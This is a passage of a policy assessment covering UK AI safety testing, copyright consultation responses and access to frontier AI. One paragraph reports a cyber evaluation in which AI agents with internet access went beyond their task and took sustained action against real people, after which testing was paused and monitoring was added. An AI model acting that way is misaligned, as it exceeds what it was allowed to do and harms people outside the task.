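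Some of the best Chinese models have been easier to access because they are open, meaning anyone can download and run them. The AI Security Institute tested the cyber capabilities of two, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute needed no permission for these tests, but once a model is open, it is too late to stop a dangerous capability from spreading. Open models also undermine Clifford's reason for leaving China out of the testing agreement, since people in Britain can use a Chinese model even if its developer has no British customers.

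The result on this test is mixed. The AI Security Institute has had more access to American models than Rogoyski might have feared, and has also tested Chinese ones, but a company or the White House could withdraw access to the American models at any time.

### Speed of evaluation

The first milestone the government set the AI Safety Institute at Bletchley was to be ready to assess the models due in 2024. The institute met it by testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so Rogoyski was too pessimistic about the first year when he feared that AI would have moved on before the new body could operate.

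The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which AI agents, in a few runs, went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. Staff had given the agents access to the internet, as a real attacker would have. The institute reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It resumed most of its evaluations only around the end of September.

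The pause was a reasonable response to the incident, but Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models all came out during it. Even if the companies had handed the models over, the British testers could not have run their most dangerous cyber tests on them in the usual way.

Even a faster test just before release would come too late for risks that appear during development. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, AI Security Institute staff wrote that risks were now appearing at this earlier stage and that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. Rogoyski's broader worry about being overtaken looks better founded on this evidence than it did in 2024.

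### Influence on deployment

The best evidence of influence is the flaws that the AI Security Institute has found before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the Institute highly effective and cite its parent department's annual report, which records dozens of vulnerabilities found this way. Developers can fix a weakness they learn of before release, which probably matters more to the public than anything in the Declaration. But the number of flaws found does not show how many the developers fixed, or whether any finding delayed a release.

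It has also had influence abroad. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and safety organisations in several countries use its testing tools. This comes close to the international collaboration that Rogoyski called paramount in October 2023, although it spreads the ability to test models without giving anyone the power to act on the results.

The AI Security Institute does not claim such a power. In its October 2026 plan it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and would instead help the industry develop best practice that could later become formal standards. This may help companies that already want to be careful, but a company under commercial pressure to release a model can ignore it. Clifford warned MPs in 2023 that this pressure would grow, pointing out that OpenAI had no serious competitor when it spent six months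 testing GPT-4.

The US government has been much more successful at controlling who gets a model. Earlier in 2026, according to Stan, it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In September it asked that British testers wait, and Anthropic appears to have complied.

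## Submissions to government and Parliament after the summit

The institute's most detailed policy work after the Bletchley summit was on copyright. The government ran a consultation on copyright and AI from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, and the institute responded jointly with the DECaDE research centre. The University of Surrey has published their answers in full. DECaDE also replied separately in its *Response to the UK Government Open Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which conflicts with the joint response on several points.

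Developers of generative AI copy enormous numbers of texts, images and recordings to train their models, and copyright covers many of these works. UK law has an exception for data mining (the automated analysis of large collections of material) in non-commercial research, but no equivalent for commercial AI training. The government asked respondents to choose between four options:

- **Option 0:** leave the law as it is
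- **Option 1:** strengthen copyright so that developers need a licence in all cases
- **Option 2:** create a broad exception for data mining, with no opt-out
- **Option 3:** create an exception that lets rights holders opt out, and make developers more open about what they train on

The government preferred Option 3 at the time, and so did the institute.

### Why the institute preferred an opt-out

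The institute mainly argued that if developers had to get permission first, many small research teams and startups could not clear the rights quickly enough or for enough works. It also wanted the UK to stay in line with the EU, whose 2019 copyright directive has a similar exception. It said a less permissive position, "such as Options 1 and 2", would make the UK less competitive. Option 2 was the most permissive of the four, so the institute presumably meant Options 0 and 1.

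The friction argument is stronger for startups than for universities. Academics already have the exception for non-commercial research, so unless Option 1 had removed it, compulsory licensing would have mainly affected companies and academic projects with a commercial purpose. The competitiveness argument is also limited, because matching the EU would still have left the UK with stricter rules than some other countries. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some respondents from the AI and research sectors opposed Option 3 for this reason.

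The institute did not want the UK to compete by being as permissive as possible. It argued that AI developers themselves need people to keep making new work, because models trained increasingly on the output of other models may get worse, a problem known as model collapse.

### The institute's additions to Option 3

The institute wanted creators to be able to opt out of some uses of AI and not others. An illustrator might accept AI that classifies or recommends her pictures but refuse to let a company train an image generator on them. The EU's opt-out does not distinguish between these uses, and the institute pointed out that a blanket refusal could cast doubt on ordinary search and photo-editing tools.

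Software would have to read these choices, since nobody could check billions of files by hand. The institute therefore recommended open standards such as C2PA, which attaches a record of an image's origin and permitted uses to the file. DECaDE had a stake in this recommendation because, by its own account, its researchers helped to develop C2PA and have commercialised technology for tracing images. But the standard is free of patents, and the institute asked the government to endorse open standards without making any single one compulsory.

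The institute thought a financial penalty might not be enough if a developer ignored an opt-out. A large company could treat the penalty as the price of a licence that the creator had refused to sell, which a university or startup could not afford to do. The institute suggested that the law might also require the developer to retrain the model without the work.

The institute was more sympathetic to developers on transparency. It thought full disclosure of training data could expose trade secrets, so it proposed that developers formally declare that they had obtained their data lawfully and respected any opt-outs. They would also summarise the kinds of data they had used and the licences that covered them. Developers of open-source models would have to publish details of their training datasets. For safety-critical uses, developers would make the data and the design of the training process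 available, though perhaps not publicly, and a trusted body such as the AI Security Institute could hold the records.

This last idea would need a law behind it, because the AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation and a developer with something to hide would be the least likely to hand over its records. Yet the Surrey institute expected existing regulatory powers to be sufficient for transparency in general. In its separate response, DECaDE said regulatory backing would be "essential" for any transparency measure to work. DECaDE's position is more convincing, because an attestation gives little assurance if nobody has the power to check it.

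The two responses also differ on research. The institute suggested that creators might be able to set a "don't use for research" flag, which even non-commercial researchers would have to obey. DECaDE opposed any opt-out from non-commercial research, because the EU has none and introducing one would put British academics at a disadvantage.

### How the proposal would work for one photograph

Suppose a photographer puts a picture on her website. She wants search engines to find it but doesn't want anyone to train an image generator on it, so she adds a C2PA marker that allows indexing and forbids generative training. Under the proposal, when an AI developer's crawler (a program that collects material from the web) reaches her site, the developer must read the marker and leave the picture out of its generative training data. A search company can still index it.

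Then somebody reposts the picture on a social network, which strips out the marker. The institute said all social platforms were removing this kind of information. Another crawler finds the copy, detects no marker and adds the picture to a training set. The crawler's developer has probably done nothing wrong under the institute's proposal. It has to obey any opt-out that arrives with the picture, but does not have to look for other copies to check whether the photographer objected. The institute thought current technology could not do this accurately enough at the necessary scale.

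The photographer could reduce the risk with a hidden watermark, which can survive reposting and lead software back to the missing record. Another method, fingerprinting, identifies a picture by its appearance and looks it up in a registry. DECaDE favoured both. The institute accepted that such measures would reduce the problem without preventing it, but also said nobody should have to rely on a registry to learn whether a work was off limits. This is hard to reconcile with fingerprinting, which needs some kind of registry.

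She would also have trouble getting a remedy. The institute proposed that developers who ignore an opt-out should have to retrain their models, but this developer never received one. The institute also wanted penalties for deliberately stripping markers, but penalising the social network would not remove her picture from the model. She might not learn that it was there, since the developer could truthfully attest that it had respected every opt-out it found. DECaDE noted that a developer might have to reveal its training data in court, but she would have to sue first, probably over a very small loss.

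DECaDE discussed an easier case, in which a hobby photographer's marker stays in place and a developer ignores it. It found the remedies under existing law both too weak and too severe, because a court would award almost nothing for the lost income but could in theory make the developer take the whole model offline and retrain it. DECaDE proposed sanctions based on how much unauthorised material the developer had used overall, whether it had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and how much profit it had made. Only developers that had taken a significant share of their data without authorisation would have to retrain. This proposal is better than the joint one, which did not say how many ignored opt-outs should oblige a company to rebuild a model.

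### Objections from the creative industries

Many people in the creative industries thought an opt-out was unworkable and would let AI companies learn from their work without paying, then compete with them. Armstrong, writing for City St George's, University of London, reports that more than a thousand musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, protested by releasing a silent album recorded in empty studios. Some academics also opposed Option 3. RAi UK (2025), a national research programme on responsible AI, did not think an opt-out was the most effective way to strike a balance, particularly for creators who object to the use of their work.

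The institute said that, to be practical, the choices should be simple and markers should work everywhere. That would help a creator who controls the file, but not one whose work is already circulating without a marker. DECaDE was more open about the burden on creators, saying that they would need to understand how different AI tools might use their work and that some would refuse everything.

The institute was pessimistic about paying creators. It said that paying all of them would either discourage developers from using British data or leave each creator with a vanishingly small amount, which it compared with what musicians earn from Spotify. It did recommend extended collective licensing, a system common in the Nordic countries in which one organisation sells licences for a whole field, including for creators who are not members, unless they opt out. This could spread payments more widely,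 but under Option 3 developers would have little reason to buy the licences unless many creators had first opted out of the exception, because they could otherwise use the works for free.

Neither response gave a firm answer on models trained abroad. The institute wanted to encourage foreign developers to comply with UK copyright law. It asked whether the UK would forbid access to models trained on terms the UK considered unacceptable, but did not say whether the UK should. Without such a rule, a developer could avoid the opt-out by training in a more permissive country.

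The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which had worked with the laboratory of the institute's co-director, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. In 2025 the High Court also rejected Getty's argument that Stability AI had infringed its copyright in the UK in other ways. Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

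### What the government decided

The government received 11,520 responses, most of which reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* reported that 88% of respondents supported the option that favoured rights holders and only 3% supported Option 3. Many respondents used template letters, and the figures don't represent the general public, but they do show how isolated the institute was among respondents.

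In March 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out. It said there was no consensus and that it was uncertain whether changing the law would bring much AI investment to the UK. That uncertainty weakened both the institute's case and the government's own, since both had relied on competitiveness. The government did not adopt compulsory licensing either. It promised to gather more evidence and to make no change until it was confident that a reform would work, so the law stays as it is for now (Option 0).

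The UK Government's position was closer to the institute's on some details. It supported market-led technical standards and proposed to develop best practice on transparency, but it did not propose retraining as a remedy and decided not to intervene in licensing for now. It is also exploring new rights over a person's face and voice, which the institute had wanted strongly protected.

The institute and the government disagreed about whether UK law should keep protecting works that a computer generates without a human author, as it has since 1988. The institute said this protection was critical because it gives companies a reason to invest in creative AI. The government saw no evidence of its continuing value and proposed to remove it, while keeping copyright for works that people make with AI assistance.

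DECaDE welcomed the outcome even though it had backed Option 3. DECaDE's *Government Response to Lords’ Inquiry on AI and Copyright* (2026) reports that its director, John Collomosse, who is also a fellow of the institute, gave evidence to a House of Lords committee in December 2025. DECaDE's evidence treated copyright as a problem of keeping rights information attached to works as they move between platforms and into AI systems. The centre says the government has given prominence to areas in which the centre has provided "sustained thought leadership", including licensing and labelling. Many other respondents wanted the same things, so the overlap doesn't show how much DECaDE influenced the decision.

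Progress since then has been slow. *Protect creators' rights*, Edward Phelan's petition to Parliament, asked for a legal duty to disclose the copyrighted works used to train AI, and received more than 10,000 signatures. In August 2026 the government replied only that it would look at best practice as part of a review. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, wrote to ask the government which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. Her letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), also asked when a consultation on digital replicas of people, due that summer, would begin.

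### Cyber security and evidence to Parliament

In August 2024 Rogoyski and Alan Woodward, a professor at the Surrey Centre for Cyber Security, answered a government call for views on the cyber security of AI. The university's notice of their paper quotes a former minister on the need to protect users but does not summarise their recommendations. The government published a voluntary code of practice on the subject in January 2025.

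The University of Surrey also says that a House of Lords committee cited written evidence from its experts 11 times in a report on AI and creative technology scaleups (young, fast-growing companies). Those citations may support background facts rather than recommendations, so the number alone does not show that the committee took the experts' advice.

The strongest testimony to the institute's influence comes from Greg Clark, the former chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. His committee visited the institute early in its inquiry into the governance of AI. In May 2024, in a video that the university quotes, Clark said the visit had been "very important in shaping the direction of enquiry". He was in a position to know, so his statement is better evidence than the university's description of its own work. But he was thanking his hosts at the end of a parliament,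 and he did not name any conclusion the committee reached because of them.

### Members' comments in 2025 and 2026

In *The UK government wants to unleash AI's huge potential*, Rogoyski (2025) welcomed the ambition and more interventionist approach of the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025. The plan had 50 recommendations on matters such as computing power, skills and AI in public services. He wanted it to include measurable targets and suggested support for the industries and workers that AI disrupts most. He also expected concern about sharing medical data with AI companies, and asked for assurances that the public would keep its privacy and the value of the data. The plan promised to strengthen the AI Safety Institute, but he noted that the leading companies had far more resources than the institute.

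By 2026 he was more worried about whether the UK could count on access to American AI at all. In June the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 1 July. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argued that countries now need frontier AI to defend their computer networks, and that another government can cut off their access to it.

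They considered it impossible for the UK to compete head-on with the US and China in building such models. According to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), they made five recommendations:

- run frontier AI on local computers, so that a foreign government cannot switch it off
- record the possible loss of access in national risk registers and in procurement terms
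- negotiate guarantees of access between governments rather than through commercial contracts
- invest in the AI capability that a mid-sized country can afford, especially in training skilled people
- keep spending on basic cyber security

The first recommendation depends on having a model to run. The UK could use open models, or an American company could agree to install its model on British computers, but the US government could block the second arrangement with the same kind of export control. Woodward and Rogoyski saw a problem with open models too, because many of the best are Chinese and the US has reportedly considered restricting their use at home. If it persuaded its allies to do the same, one government would control both the UK's main supply of AI and its fallback.

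A guarantee between governments could help, but only while the American government kept its word. Within weeks of the paper's publication, the White House had asked companies to hold new models back from British testers. The paper's best argument for restraint was that allies who cannot rely on access will pay to build their own systems, as Europe built the Galileo satellites when it feared losing American GPS.

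Their last recommendation is the easiest to carry out. They noted that the AI-assisted attacks documented so far had relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. They concluded that, for a country with limited money, fixing these weaknesses in critical infrastructure buys more protection per pound today than training an advanced model. In 2024 Rogoyski had wanted the UK to spend substantially more on AI just to stay competitive, but by 2026 he was more selective about which areas of AI the country could afford to compete in.
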